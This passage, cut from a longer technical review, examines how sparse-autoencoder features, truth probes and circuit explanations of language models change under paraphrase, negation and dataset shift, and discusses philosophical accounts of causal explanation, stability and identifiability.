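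The study shows how strongly features depend on surrounding text, but not how many would change if someone reworded a question. None of the six changes is an ordinary paraphrase, and the example is a statement, so it has no answer to hold constant.

### Rare features and a fixed budget

Huang and colleagues used paraphrases in their study of TopK autoencoders, which give every feature a score, keep the k highest and set the rest to zero. A feature can drop out of the top k because another feature's score rises. For example, if k is 3, rewording "The ferry was cancelled because of fog" as "Fog led to the cancellation of the ferry" could move the fourth-ranked feature into third place, and the feature it displaced would be set to zero even if its own score hadn't changed.

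| Feature | Original score | Paraphrase score | Active in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 9.00 | 8.80 | Both |
| Transport | 6.00 | 6.10 | Both |
| Ferries | 2.10 | 2.12 | Original only |
| Bad weather | 2.04 | 2.20 | Paraphrase only |

The score for ferries rises slightly, but the score for bad weather rises more, so bad weather replaces ferries as the third active feature and the activation for ferries drops from 2.10 to zero. The two sets of active features share only two of four features, an overlap of 0.5, although no score changed by more than 8%. Without the limit of three active features, all four would have been active both times.

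To measure such losses in GPT-2 small, the team had GPT-4o paraphrase short texts and reviewed the results by hand. They then calculated how often a feature active on the original stayed active on the paraphrase. The loss was concentrated in rare features (those active on 0.5–5% of inputs). With 12,288 features and k = 128, rare features stayed active in 58.5% of cases, compared with 95.6% for features active on at least half of all inputs.

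The researchers varied k and dictionary size separately. Raising k from 32 to 128 reduced the figure for rare features from 64.5% to 49.7%, averaged over three dictionary sizes. Quadrupling the dictionary size changed the figure by at most two percentage points. A larger k also made the reconstruction more accurate, so developers who judge an autoencoder by its reconstruction would tend to choose a setting that makes rare features less reliable.

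Features close to the cutoff were the most likely to leave the active set. The closest eighth left in 94.1% of cases, and the farthest eighth in 0.6%. In one example, a sentence about the band BIGBANG, a rare feature fell from 128th place, the last place within the cutoff, to 155th.

Competition probably explains only part of this. With k = 128, the lowest selected scores are often negative, and the autoencoder sets those to zero as well. A feature can drop out because its score falls below zero, even if no competitor has displaced it. Some of the features in the team's examples had negative scores from the start, so they were never active. The figures for distance from the cutoff cover almost exactly 128 features per pair of texts, which suggests they include such cases too.

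A larger k also includes weaker features, which small changes can more easily switch off, so the lower average doesn't mean that any particular feature became less stable. The team averaged the activations of all tokens in a text before computing the features, although the autoencoder had learned to reconstruct single tokens. The percentages may differ for features measured at one word, as in an attribution graph.

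### Changes in the model and changes added by the dictionary

When a paraphrase changes the activations from x to x + δ, the score of feature i changes by e_i · δ. This change comes from the model. The dictionary's rule for which features count as active can then turn a small change in score into the loss of a feature. Comparing the scores before the rule is applied with the active features afterwards would separate the two effects. In the ferry example, the scores hardly change, so nearly all of the apparent instability comes from the dictionary.

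Huang's results show that the dictionary contributes to the instability in GPT-2 small. The model and the paraphrases were the same for every k, so the model cannot account for the 15-point drop. The team also trained an autoencoder to keep a text's active features ranked above their closest competitors on its paraphrase. Without any change to GPT-2, this raised the share of cases in which rare features stayed active from 58.5% to 70.7%, and from 46.7% to 55.5% on a larger set of new texts. The same training made little difference in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the share was already 92.9%, and none in Gemma-2-9B. The remaining loss could come from the dictionary or the model.

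The feature changes that Mei and Ma measured seem to come mostly from the model rather than the autoencoders. None of their 27 autoencoders fixes how many features can be active at once, so one feature becoming active did not force another out. In Pythia-70M, they also blocked attention to the added sentences while leaving the autoencoder unchanged. The feature changes shrank to 5.5% of their original size for irrelevant context and 9.6% for distracting context, so most of the effect in that model came from attention to the added text. They report this check only for Pythia, which responded unusually strongly to added sentences.

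Pruning adds another source of instability to attribution graphs. When researchers keep only the features that account for 95% of total influence, a feature can drop out because others become more influential. A consensus graph, which keeps only what recurs across several phrasings, would then omit that feature even if it was active on all of them. Running the model once on the phrasing where the feature is missing would show whether it was inactive or only pruned.

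## Truth probes on reworded statements and questions

A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into many features, while a truth probe uses the activation to predict only whether a statement or an answer to a question is correct. Such a probe could flag a model's mistakes, but only if its prediction stays the same when someone rewords the claim. Recent studies disagree on whether it does, largely because they test different things.

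### Training a truth probe

Researchers train a truth probe on statements with known truth values, such as "Lima is a city in Peru" and "Lima is a city in Chile". If h is the residual stream at one layer, usually at the statement's last word, a linear probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The weights define a direction in activation space. Moving an activation along this direction changes the probe's reading, and moving it at right angles doesn't.

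A simpler method sets w to the average activation of the true statements minus the average of the false ones. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, tested a version of this on nine models. They reduced the activations to a few dimensions related to correctness, then checked which of the two averages each activation was closer to. Its AUC was within 0.02 of a trained probe's. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

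Researchers hope that the model itself represents truth along this direction, whatever a statement's topic or wording. Training doesn't guarantee that, because it finds whatever separates the true examples from the false ones. If the true statements are longer, w may partly measure length. To test whether the direction affects the model's answers, Cho and colleagues added multiples of w to the activations of Qwen2-7B while it answered 617 questions. The error rate fell from 61% with the most negative multiple to 52% with the most positive, while a random direction changed it by less than one percentage point.

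### The first truth directions

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues found a truth direction without labels by looking for one that gave consistent readings on pairs of opposite answers. A year later, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks to tell true statements from false ones. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then argued that a linear probe is enough. Their probes worked across datasets, and changing activations along the probe directions affected how the model treated a statement.

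Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on negated versions of the statements they were trained on. A probe that detected truth should also have classified statements correctly when "not" was added.

### Three reasons for a failure

Suppose a probe gives true statements scores (w · h + b) near 2 and false ones near −2, and labels everything above 0 as true. If a new wording adds the same vector d to every activation, every score changes by w · d. With w · d = −5, true statements score near −3 and false ones near −7. The probe now labels everything false, so its accuracy drops to 50%. But every true statement still scores above every false one, so the AUC stays at 1, and moving the threshold to −5 is enough to restore the accuracy.

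The probe may instead have learned a surface cue, such as length, that the new wording removes. In that case the ranking fails too, but a new probe trained on the reworded statements works. If the new probe also does badly, the model probably separates true from false less clearly when the statements are reworded.

| Cause | AUC of the old probe | AUC of a new probe trained on the rewordings |
|---|---|---|
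| Threshold no longer fits | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Old probe relied on surface cues | Falls | Unchanged |
| Model separates reworded claims less well | Falls | Falls |

The model might also separate true from false reworded claims equally well but along a different direction, which would give the same probe results as a surface cue. To tell these apart, researchers can train a probe on several wordings and test it on one it has not seen. If the probe works on the new wording, the wordings share a direction that the original probe missed. Success on the training wordings alone doesn't show this, because a probe can combine two directions that each work for only one wording.

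### New probes for altered statements

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained a new probe for each altered version of their data, so cues learned from the original wording can't explain their results.

They tested ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama 3, OLMo, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. One dataset was Azaria and Mitchell's true and false statements. The others were TruthfulQA, OpenBookQA (school science) and MMLU (questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects), for which they joined each question to one of its possible answers. They altered the texts in five ways:

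- adding one to five typos
- inserting stray punctuation, at intervals from 25 characters down to 5
- rearranging clauses in the style of Yoda, as in "Much to learn, you still have"
- translating the text into French or Spanish by machine
- negating the statement

They used a linear probe, a small neural network and a method called P(True), which needs no activations. For P(True), they showed the model six solved examples, asked it whether a statement was (A) correct or (B) incorrect, and computed P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)).

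To measure how unusual each altered dataset was for a model, the team used the average perplexity of its texts:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(u_i | u_1 … u_(i−1)))

Here u_i is the i-th of N tokens. They then fitted a line to AUC against perplexity. For Llama-3.1-8B on the true and false statements, AUC for all three methods started at 0.96 or higher and fell as perplexity rose. The slope was −0.64 for P(True) and about −0.45 for the two probes. AUC also fell on the other three datasets, most steeply on MMLU.

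The slopes are hard to compare between models. The paper calls them standardised, but a standardised slope with one predictor can't be below −1, and the reported values go as low as −5.30. If they measure the change in AUC per unit of perplexity, a model with lower perplexity on all texts gets a steeper slope for the same total drop in AUC. This could be why the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, appears to be the least robust.

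The fall is also less general than the paper suggests. For the small neural network on Gemma-3-4B, the slope was close to zero or too uncertain to distinguish from zero on all four datasets. For the linear probe on the two Gemma models, the slope was exactly 0.00 in seven of eight cases, possibly only because the probe never learned the task.

For Llama and OLMo, the results suggest that the model separates true from false statements less well when they are altered, since new probes fail too. However, the team kept the layer that had worked best on the original text and always read the last token, so the information could have moved to another layer or token. A typo can also destroy information, for instance by turning one name into another.

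Haller and colleagues repeated the test on MMLU questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered correctly, and AUC fell about as fast. But they checked those answers only in the original wording, and if the model no longer knows an answer after the change, an accurate probe should reflect that. They left natural paraphrases for future work because paraphrases that are unusual enough and still keep the meaning are hard to generate.

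Typos, punctuation changes and changed word order lowered AUC in proportion to how much they raised perplexity. Translation lowered AUC more sharply but hardly raised perplexity, so unusual text can't be the only cause of the loss.

### A fall from 0.9997 to near chance

The largest reported loss under paraphrase is in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026). The probes had an AUC of at least 0.9997 on the original TruthfulQA questions, but between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases. The drop was similar whether the paraphrases used synonyms, changed the sentence structure, or came from translating the questions into another language and back.

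Zolfaghari fine-tuned two copies of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers, and trained these probes to tell the copies' activations apart. The probes therefore do not separate true from false claims within one model. Without fine-tuning, the same procedure reached an AUC of only 0.72–0.84. In a control experiment, a probe also distinguished two copies fine-tuned on random data unrelated to honesty, with an AUC of 0.99–1.00 from the first layer. Fine-tuning evidently changes the activations enough to identify the copy.

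The fingerprint's direction was almost perpendicular to the honesty direction, and the paper concludes that the two are largely separate. But the fingerprint came from a different pair of copies than the honest and dishonest ones. Those two could have their own fingerprint in another direction, and the probe may mostly detect that fingerprint.

The paraphrase test also used new copies of the model. Zolfaghari had lost the original computing environment, so these copies may have had different fine-tuning settings from those in the main experiment. If the probe came from the main copies, it could fail on the new ones even with the original questions. A score for the 106 test questions in their original wording would have shown whether this happened, but the paper doesn't give one.

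The main probes still scored 0.91–1.00 on MMLU, where the questions are completely different. A direction that works on entirely new questions would probably also work when a few words are replaced with synonyms, so a change in the copies more likely caused the collapse than the paraphrasing did.

### Answers with an added phrase

Cho and colleagues report an AUC of 0.926 on reworded answers, which seems to contradict that collapse. They trained a probe on Qwen2-7B's activations for TruthfulQA answers and tested it on answers to other questions. Each test answer appeared in its original form and with one of four openings: "The answer is:", "To be precise,", "In other words," and "Simply put,".

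The answer and the last token, which the probe reads, are the same in every version. The result shows that the probe still works when an introductory phrase is added, but it doesn't show whether the probe would work with synonyms or a new sentence structure.

The team reports a drop of 7.2% because it compares the probe's result with its score of 0.998 on its training answers. This drop combines the effect of the added phrases with that of unseen questions. In the team's main experiment, a probe for the same model scored 0.94 on unseen questions without added phrases, so the phrases themselves lowered the score little or not at all.

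### One medical question in four styles

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) ran a better-controlled comparison in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, testing the same unseen facts in every wording. They took 500 questions from MedQA, which is based on US medical licensing exams, and paired each with its correct answer and a wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every pair in four styles, or registers: textbook, patient, colloquial and clinical note. One question became "Most common etiology R-sided HF?" as a clinical note and "ok so what actually causes right side heart failure lol" in colloquial style.

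Four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters were then asked whether each answer was medically correct, and a linear probe took their activations at the end of that request as input. The table shows the average AUC on 100 facts held out from the probes' training.

| Style of the test questions | Trained on textbook style | Trained on the same style as the test | Trained on all four styles |
|---|---|---|---|
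| Textbook | 0.780 | 0.780 | 0.763 |
| Patient | 0.728 | 0.790 | 0.767 |
| Colloquial | 0.696 | 0.730 | 0.725 |
| Clinical note | 0.631 | 0.684 | 0.663 |

Mishra and colleagues report an average loss of about 0.10 and call the direction largely robust to style. That description is generous, because the textbook probe was originally only 0.28 better than guessing. It loses about a third of this advantage on average, and more than half on clinical notes.

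A probe trained on patient-style questions does as well on those questions as the textbook probe does on textbook questions. The models therefore still separate correct from wrong answers in that style, and the loss came from the textbook probe. Training a new probe on clinical notes recovers only about 0.05 of the 0.15 lost. Either the models handle the notes less well, or the shorthand leaves out useful information. The models' own Yes/No probabilities were also less accurate outside textbook style, by 0.063 on average.

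This pattern agrees with Haller and colleagues' results. Patient-style questions have an average perplexity of 13, close to the 9 of textbook questions, and a new probe recovers the whole loss. Clinical notes have a perplexity of 62, and much of the loss remains even with a new probe. The two studies reach opposite conclusions partly because one emphasises the loss and the other what survives.

The reported loss also depends on the choice of layer. The team picked the best layer separately for each style, using the test facts, which someone using the probe in practice couldn't do. When they chose one layer from textbook questions alone, the average loss rose to 0.160.

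The best threshold for Llama-3-8B varied widely, from 0.64 for textbook questions to 0.97 for patient questions and 0.04 for colloquial ones. The reported scores imply that, at the usual threshold of 0.5, the probe for Gemma-3-4B accepted only about 11 of 100 correct answers in clinical notes and rejected about 96 of 100 wrong ones. At the best threshold, it would have accepted about 59 and rejected about 64. Accuracy would have risen from 53.5% to 61.5%, still below the 69.5% for textbook questions, so a poorly placed threshold accounts for only part of the failure.

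The team also tested the textbook probe on 84 medical questions that people had posted on Reddit. It scored 0.695 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.680 for Llama-3-8B, similar to its scores on the rewritten patient and colloquial questions, but only 0.606 and 0.542 for the two Gemma models. For the larger models, at least, the result doesn't depend on Sonnet's imitation of how patients write. Sonnet still wrote both the correct and wrong answers, taking the correct ones from doctors' replies.

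### Negated statements

Negating a statement reverses its truth, so it isn't a rewording. It is still a useful test, because a probe for truth should give a high score to a true negated statement such as "Lima is not a city in Chile".

For Llama-3.1-8B, Haller and colleagues' new probes separated true from false negated statements as well as they separated the original statements, but P(True) did noticeably worse. The team concludes that Levinstein and Herrmann had found a fault in the trained probe rather than in the model's representation.

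Another possible explanation is that the activations record only whether Lima and Chile belong together, regardless of the "not". A new probe trained on negated statements could then learn that a match means the statement is false, and lose no accuracy. P(True) can't make that adjustment because it involves no new training. Training one probe on affirmative and negated statements together would test this explanation, because a match would indicate that an affirmative statement is true but a negated one is false.

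Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler reported in 2024 that two dimensions capture truth for both kinds of statement, and that one of them depends on whether the statement is negated. In simplified form, let g be the part of the difference between true and false statements that stays the same under negation, and r the part that reverses. The difference is g + r for affirmative statements and g − r for negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements uses w = g + r, so the gap between true and false scores on negated statements is

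(g + r) · (g − r) = |g|² − |r|²

If r is larger than g, the gap is negative and the probe ranks negated statements backwards. A probe along g alone would avoid this problem if g and r are perpendicular.

Mishra and colleagues also list negation as a weakness of their probe, but on thin evidence. They read the probe's most confident errors on Llama-3-8B by hand, and 7 of the 32 they classified were correct answers that contained a negation. One was "Bromocriptine is not likely to be the causative agent", which the probe scored 0.000. They didn't count how many negated answers the probe judged correctly.

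### Other datasets

A new dataset changes the wording, the topics and the kinds of wrong answers together. On medical questions from MMLU, the textbook probe's AUC was 0.12 lower than on MedQA, and on MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance exam questions, it was 0.21 lower. Mishra and colleagues conclude that changing the dataset harms the probe much more than changing the style. But for the other datasets they kept the layer chosen on textbook questions. Under the same rule, changing the style lowers the AUC by 0.160, more than switching to MMLU but less than switching to MedMCQA.

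Answer length may exaggerate the contrast with MedMCQA. When Sonnet rewrote the answers, it tended to make correct ones longer than wrong ones. Word count alone separated correct from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.60–0.77 on the rewritten MedQA answers, but only 0.52 on the original MedMCQA answers. A probe that relied partly on length would therefore transfer well between Sonnet's styles but badly to MedMCQA.

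Two further results fit the suspicion that the probe relies partly on answer length. The probe still scored only 0.56 when Sonnet rewrote 100 MedMCQA questions but not their answers, and it scored 0.73 when Sonnet rewrote the answers too. The team argues that length can't affect its comparisons because it prepared all inputs in the same way, but the original MedMCQA answers had not gone through Sonnet. Length isn't the only thing the probe uses, since a version trained and tested on MedQA's original answers, where length barely predicts which answer is correct, still scored 0.65.

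Cho and colleagues found larger failures when probes were trained on one general dataset and tested on another. Probes trained on TruthfulQA had an average AUC of 0.39–0.66 on three other sets of questions and claims, depending on the model. On HaluEval, a collection of hallucinated and correct answers, most scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rank wrong answers above correct ones. Probes trained on HaluEval itself scored about 0.98 or higher. The models' activations therefore distinguished HaluEval's correct answers from its wrong ones, but the direction learned from TruthfulQA didn't capture the difference.

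### True or false, valid or invalid, yes or no

Researchers can also leave a statement unchanged and reword the question they ask about it. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, had Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B classify about 9,000 statements as true or false, as valid or invalid, or by answering yes or no. For each version of the question, they trained a linear probe to predict the model's answer from its activations on the statement alone:

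p(y) = exp(w_y · h + b_y) / Σ exp(w_y′ · h + b_y′)

Here y is one of the two possible answers, and the sum runs over both. The probe learns to match the probabilities the model gives these answers, whether or not they are correct.

For Llama, the probes predicted the answers about equally well for all three versions and at every layer. For Gemma, the results varied considerably, especially in the early layers. Valer and colleagues suggest that Llama encodes the property earlier, while Gemma represents it more abstractly in its middle layers.

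However, the activation h is the same for all three versions, because the model processes the statement without the question. The differences for Gemma must therefore come from the answers the probe has to predict. "Valid" isn't an exact synonym of "true", so the model may reasonably answer that version differently.

Llama's stable scores don't show that the three probes share a direction either, since each version has its own probe. Using the true/false probe to predict the yes/no answers would test directly whether they do.

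### Training on varied wordings

Training a probe on several question styles helps with those styles. In the medical study, the probe trained on all four styles had an AUC about 0.03 higher than the textbook probe on the three non-textbook styles, and 0.02 lower on textbook questions. With the layer fixed in advance, the average gain was 0.061. But a probe trained only on patient-style questions did just as well across the four styles, with an average AUC of 0.728 against 0.729 for the probe trained on all four.

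The benefit didn't extend to new styles. Mishra and colleagues also trained probes on every pair of styles and tested them on all four, which gives twelve tests on a style missing from training. In eleven of these, the probe trained on two styles did worse than the better of the two probes trained on just one of those styles. The differences were mostly small, but adding a second style didn't make the probe's direction more general.

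Cho and colleagues trained probes on several whole datasets combined and tested them on one they had left out. The average AUC on unseen datasets rose from 0.66 to 0.91 for Qwen2-7B and from 0.39 to 0.81 for Mistral-7B. For three GPT-2 models, it rose by at most 0.05. These models are smaller than the others and have no instruction training, so either difference could explain the smaller gain.

Datasets differ in topic, layout and how people wrote the wrong answers, so a cue that works in one often fails in another. But four versions of the same questions by the same rewriter can share a cue such as answer length, and training a probe on all four does not penalize it for using that cue.

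## What a changed explanation says about the model's reason

When someone rewords a question and the explanation of the model's answer changes, the experiments support calling the original explanation wrong in only some cases. The model may have given a different answer, the method may have returned a different result for the same computation, or the model may have worked in another way.

### Five causes of a changed explanation

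| Cause | Sign that reveals it | Case |
|---|---|---|
| The answer changed too | The model replies differently, or prefers the same reply much less strongly | Feldhus and colleagues got a 3 out of 5 from Gemma-3-12B for the similarity of two sentences, and a "No" when they asked whether the two were similar |
| The method is noisy | Repeated runs or fresh samples of one wording differ just as much | Burger and colleagues found that LIME kept 84% of its top words in long film reviews after random synonym replacement, and 83% when they ran it twice on the same text |
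| Several descriptions fit equally well, and the method picks one | Each explanation works on the other prompts almost as well as on its own | Bayat Makou and colleagues found copying circuits in Pythia-410M with an overlap of 0.43 that were 95% accurate on one another's words |
| The model computes the answer differently | An explanation works well on its own prompts and fails on the others | Qwen2.5-7B's circuit for the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.80 on its own questions and 0.27 on questions about the last object |
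| The computation is shared, but the output stage differs | Internal activity copied from one format changes the answer in the other | Feldhus and colleagues changed at least 99% of Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts on three tasks with activity from rating prompts |

An explanation can change for several reasons at once. Méloux and colleagues separated noise from real variation in GPT-2 small by calculating the exact effect of each edge on each prompt and comparing it with EAP's estimate. They measured variation as the standard deviation of an edge's scores divided by the size of their mean. This ratio was often about 0.5 for the exact effects, so an edge with an average effect of 0.10 would typically vary by 0.05 from prompt to prompt. The ratio often exceeded 1 for EAP's estimates, and only the extra variation comes from the method.

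A model can also give different answers to two wordings while using a shared computation for both. In the example of the boy jumping into a lake, Feldhus and colleagues pushed the activity of one attention head along a single direction, and Gemma's rating moved smoothly from 3 to 4, so the whole-number rating seems to depend on a graded quantity. If the yes-or-no format applies a stricter cut-off to the same quantity, the model has made one judgement and reported it in two ways. An explanation of the "No" would then have to include both the judgement and the cut-off.

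Evidence that two circuits perform the same function also has limits. Bayat Makou's team could reliably detect a circuit's advantage on its own words only if that advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The team also didn't examine individual word positions or the features inside a component, where rare and common words might still differ.

### The argument from instability

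A more general argument treats any unstable explanation as mistaken:

1. The reason for an answer covers every wording of the question that means the same.
2. This explanation does not cover another such wording.
3. Therefore, this explanation is not the reason for the answer.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but both premises are open to doubt.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, traced this kind of reasoning through the research on language models. They call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Researchers had no agreed definition of faithfulness, so Jacovi and Goldberg looked at how they tested for it and found three underlying assumptions:

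- The Model Assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- The Prediction Assumption is about one model and inputs that resemble each other: "the model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar".
- The Linearity Assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others, and that each part contributes independently.

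The Prediction Assumption implies that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. This is the argument from instability, applied to a method instead of a single explanation. But Jacovi and Goldberg were describing what other researchers took for granted. They left for later work whether the assumptions are true, and said they did not necessarily endorse the Linearity Assumption.

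The phrase "if and only if" combines the claim that similar reasoning leads to similar decisions with the claim that similar decisions come from similar reasoning. The argument from instability depends on the second claim. The invented film review is a counterexample to that claim, because replacing "dull" with "drab" left the classifier's output at 0.9 but made the classifier depend more on "tedious". The review also violates the Linearity Assumption, because "dull" adds much less to the output when "tedious" is present.

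### Whether a reason has to cover every wording

The word "reason" can mean what justifies an answer or what caused it. The justification stays the same when the question is reworded. For example, the rules of addition justify the answer 62 to "27 + 35", "35 + 27" and "the sum of 27 and 35". But a circuit or a list of word scores describes what happened inside the model, which can cause an answer but not justify it. The same answer to a paraphrase may have a different cause.

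People also reach the same answer in different ways. Someone who knows by heart that 12 × 12 is 144 may have to calculate when asked how many eggs there are in twelve dozen. Memory correctly explains the first answer even though it doesn't explain the second.

The philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation, called interventionism, holds roughly that X causes Y if changing X from outside would change Y. Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2017), in *Stability, breadth and guidance*, point out that an explanation of a single event needs this relationship to hold only in some circumstances, including the actual ones. Pressing the pedal explains why a car accelerated, even though pressing it would have done nothing if the pedal had been disconnected from the motor. Similarly, a circuit can explain why GPT-2 small answered "Mary" to one prompt even if the model would answer a paraphrase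 without using that circuit.

A model could have many routines of this kind and no general one. Wu and colleagues compare this to a computer program that checks which template it has received and runs a separate algorithm for each. They informally describe a task as a set of prompts that a person can handle with one procedure. For IOI, the procedure is to find the names, discard the repeated one and output the other. A model may not have learned such a procedure even if one exists.

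Wu's team regards separate routines as a flaw in the model. They draw on the idea that intelligence is a form of compression, the ability to find a short description that predicts the data. On this view, a model that stores several algorithms where one would do has compressed the task badly. If a model has only narrow routines, an unstable explanation is incomplete because it describes one routine and leaves out the others, but there is no general reason for the researcher to find.

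If an explanation changes when the question is reworded, that can refute a general claim about how a model performs a task. A researcher who presents a circuit as the way a model performs indirect object identification (IOI) implies that it covers other wordings. If the circuit fails on ordinary paraphrases that the model answers correctly, the claim is false, although the circuit may still explain the prompts on which the researcher found it.

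### Whether the explanation has failed

The other premise is that the explanation does not cover the second wording. It may still cover that wording even if the search finds a different explanation there. In Pythia-410M, each copying circuit also covered words for which the search had returned a different circuit.

Even a real failure may be less serious than it looks. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information, which means it must be wrong for some inputs. The attacks on word scores are searches for such inputs, and a thorough enough search will probably find one for any explanation method.

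They propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead of labelling methods faithful or unfaithful. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or only for a group of similar inputs, or even only for a single input. On this view, if an explanation fails on a paraphrase, that shows a limit of the explanation but doesn't refute it everywhere. This defence is weak if the explanation holds only within very narrow limits. A user learns little about the model's next answer from a circuit that works on one sentence frame and fails on most ordinary alternatives.

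### Many explanations of one small network

Both premises also assume that an answer has one correct explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. They call an explanation "identifiable", a term from statistics, if it is the only candidate that meets the criteria for a valid explanation.

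Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. One can build XOR from simpler logical steps in several ways, including these:

(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. The team looked for explanations in two ways.

1. They ran every possible circuit on its own, with the rest of the network removed. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logical steps that matched the activity of each neuron in these circuits. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, which makes 45,543 in total.
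2. They took two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could stand for the intermediate steps. A match counted as perfect if changing the neurons always had the same effect as changing the corresponding steps. Both algorithms matched perfectly, and the team found 159 such matches altogether.

These explanations all describe the same network, with fixed weights, performing the same task. But most of them are incompatible, because they attribute different algorithms to the network or place the same algorithm in different neurons.

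Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the team started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, possibly because a network that uses its neurons for many purposes allows fewer alternatives. The decline stopped at about four functions.

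The criteria behind these counts are loose. A circuit passes if it computes XOR in isolation, even if the full network does not use it that way. Two circuits count separately even if they differ by only one redundant connection. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, whereas a language task has a vast number of prompts that could rule out candidates. However, the problem isn't confined to XOR, since the team found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They leave open whether the problem is as severe in language models, but argue that anyone who expects it to disappear at scale should show why.

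### What instability does not prove

The stability of an explanation does not prove whether it is identifiable, meaning the only valid one. A program that always returns the smallest of the 85 XOR circuits, and settles ties by a fixed rule, will return the same circuit every time, although the other 84 are equally accurate. A method that uses rough scores and few prompts could return a different circuit on each run, even if the network has only one valid circuit.

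Méloux and colleagues make the same distinction in their study of circuit discovery as statistical estimation. Non-identifiability would remain even with unlimited data, whereas some of the instability they measured may come from small samples or approximation errors. In GPT-2 small, the overlaps between resampled circuits sometimes clustered around more than one value. The method may have been switching between a few equally good circuits, but a handful of edges close to the cut-off could produce the same pattern.

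The purpose of an explanation determines whether it needs to be unique. In their XOR study, Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view on which an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control the model. Similarly, in physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results.

Circuits in a language model may not be equivalent in this way. Two circuits can agree on every prompt a researcher has tried and give different answers on a new one. When they do, a paraphrase provides useful new evidence. If one circuit reproduces the model's answers on both wordings and the other on only one, the first is the better candidate for a general explanation, although both were equally good before the test.

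### Stable causes and the wording of a prompt

Interventionism treats stability as a matter of degree. Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, calls a causal relationship stable if it still holds when background conditions change. Blanchard and colleagues define a background circumstance as anything the stated cause and effect do not specify. The claim "this circuit makes the model prefer the recipient's name" does not specify the question's wording, so the wording is part of the background. Under this account, a circuit that works for more wordings gives a better explanation, but an explanation based on a circuit that works for few can still be correct.

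An explanation can be more stable because it applies in more circumstances, a quality that Blanchard's team calls breadth. In their example, pregnancy can cause a pulmonary embolism by causing thrombosis, the formation of a blood clot. Smoking can also cause thrombosis, so "thrombosis causes embolisms" holds in more cases than "pregnancy causes embolisms". GPT-2 small's name-mover head plays a similar role in the IOI circuit, because different signals can direct it to the recipient. An explanation that starts from the head is therefore broader than one that starts from a particular signal.

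Stating the conditions an explanation depends on can also make it more stable. Blanchard's team calls this guidance. "High cholesterol causes heart disease" is unstable because it is true of low-density cholesterol but not of high-density cholesterol. Naming the harmful kind removes the exception without adding new cases. Similarly, a researcher could say that an attention head carries the noun's number to the verb when other words separate them. That claim covers no more sentences than a vague one about agreement, but readers can use it to tell where to expect the head to matter.

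An edge's average score across wordings is a poor measure of its stability, because an edge that matters for only one of two wordings can have the same average as an edge that matters for both. One circuit is clearly more stable than another if it works for every wording the other works for, plus others. If each works for some wordings that the other doesn't, the ranking depends on which wordings matter most.

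### The level at which to look for a reason

The explanation for the same answer can be stable at one level and unstable at another. The table shows what happens in GPT-2 small when the first two names in an IOI prompt change places.

| Level | Explanation of the answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | Particular connections, about 150 per prompt, direct the attention heads | The circuits form a separate group |
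| Components | A name-mover head copies the recipient's name | The same head does so |
| Signals | A signal such as "second item in a parallel pair" marks the name | The head receives different signals |
| Algorithm | The model rules out the repeated name and copies the other | The same procedure applies |

This helps explain a disagreement about the result between two teams that count mechanisms at different levels. Franco and colleagues describe two mechanisms for identifying the recipient, because the head receives different signals. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite the same result as a parallel to their own finding that different structures perform the same function.

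Philosophers speak of multiple realisation when different arrangements of parts can produce the same higher-level state. A clock, for example, can keep time with a pendulum or a quartz crystal. If any of several edges can bring "Mary" to the output, then the state "the model retrieved the recipient's name" has several realisations. An explanation that names one edge includes a detail that may not have mattered.

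Woodward calls a cause proportional to its effect if changes in the two line up and the description of the cause contains no irrelevant detail. In an example from Stephen Yablo, a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet target. "The target was scarlet" is true, but "the target was red" is the better explanation, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson one. An explanation that names a particular edge is similarly too specific if another edge could have replaced it.

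Multiple realisation alone doesn't justify ignoring the lower level. Woodward (2020), in *Downward Causation and Levels*, gives a further condition, conditional independence. Let H be the higher-level state, such as which name the model has retrieved, and let e and e′ be two sets of edges that can produce it. The edges are irrelevant, given H, if

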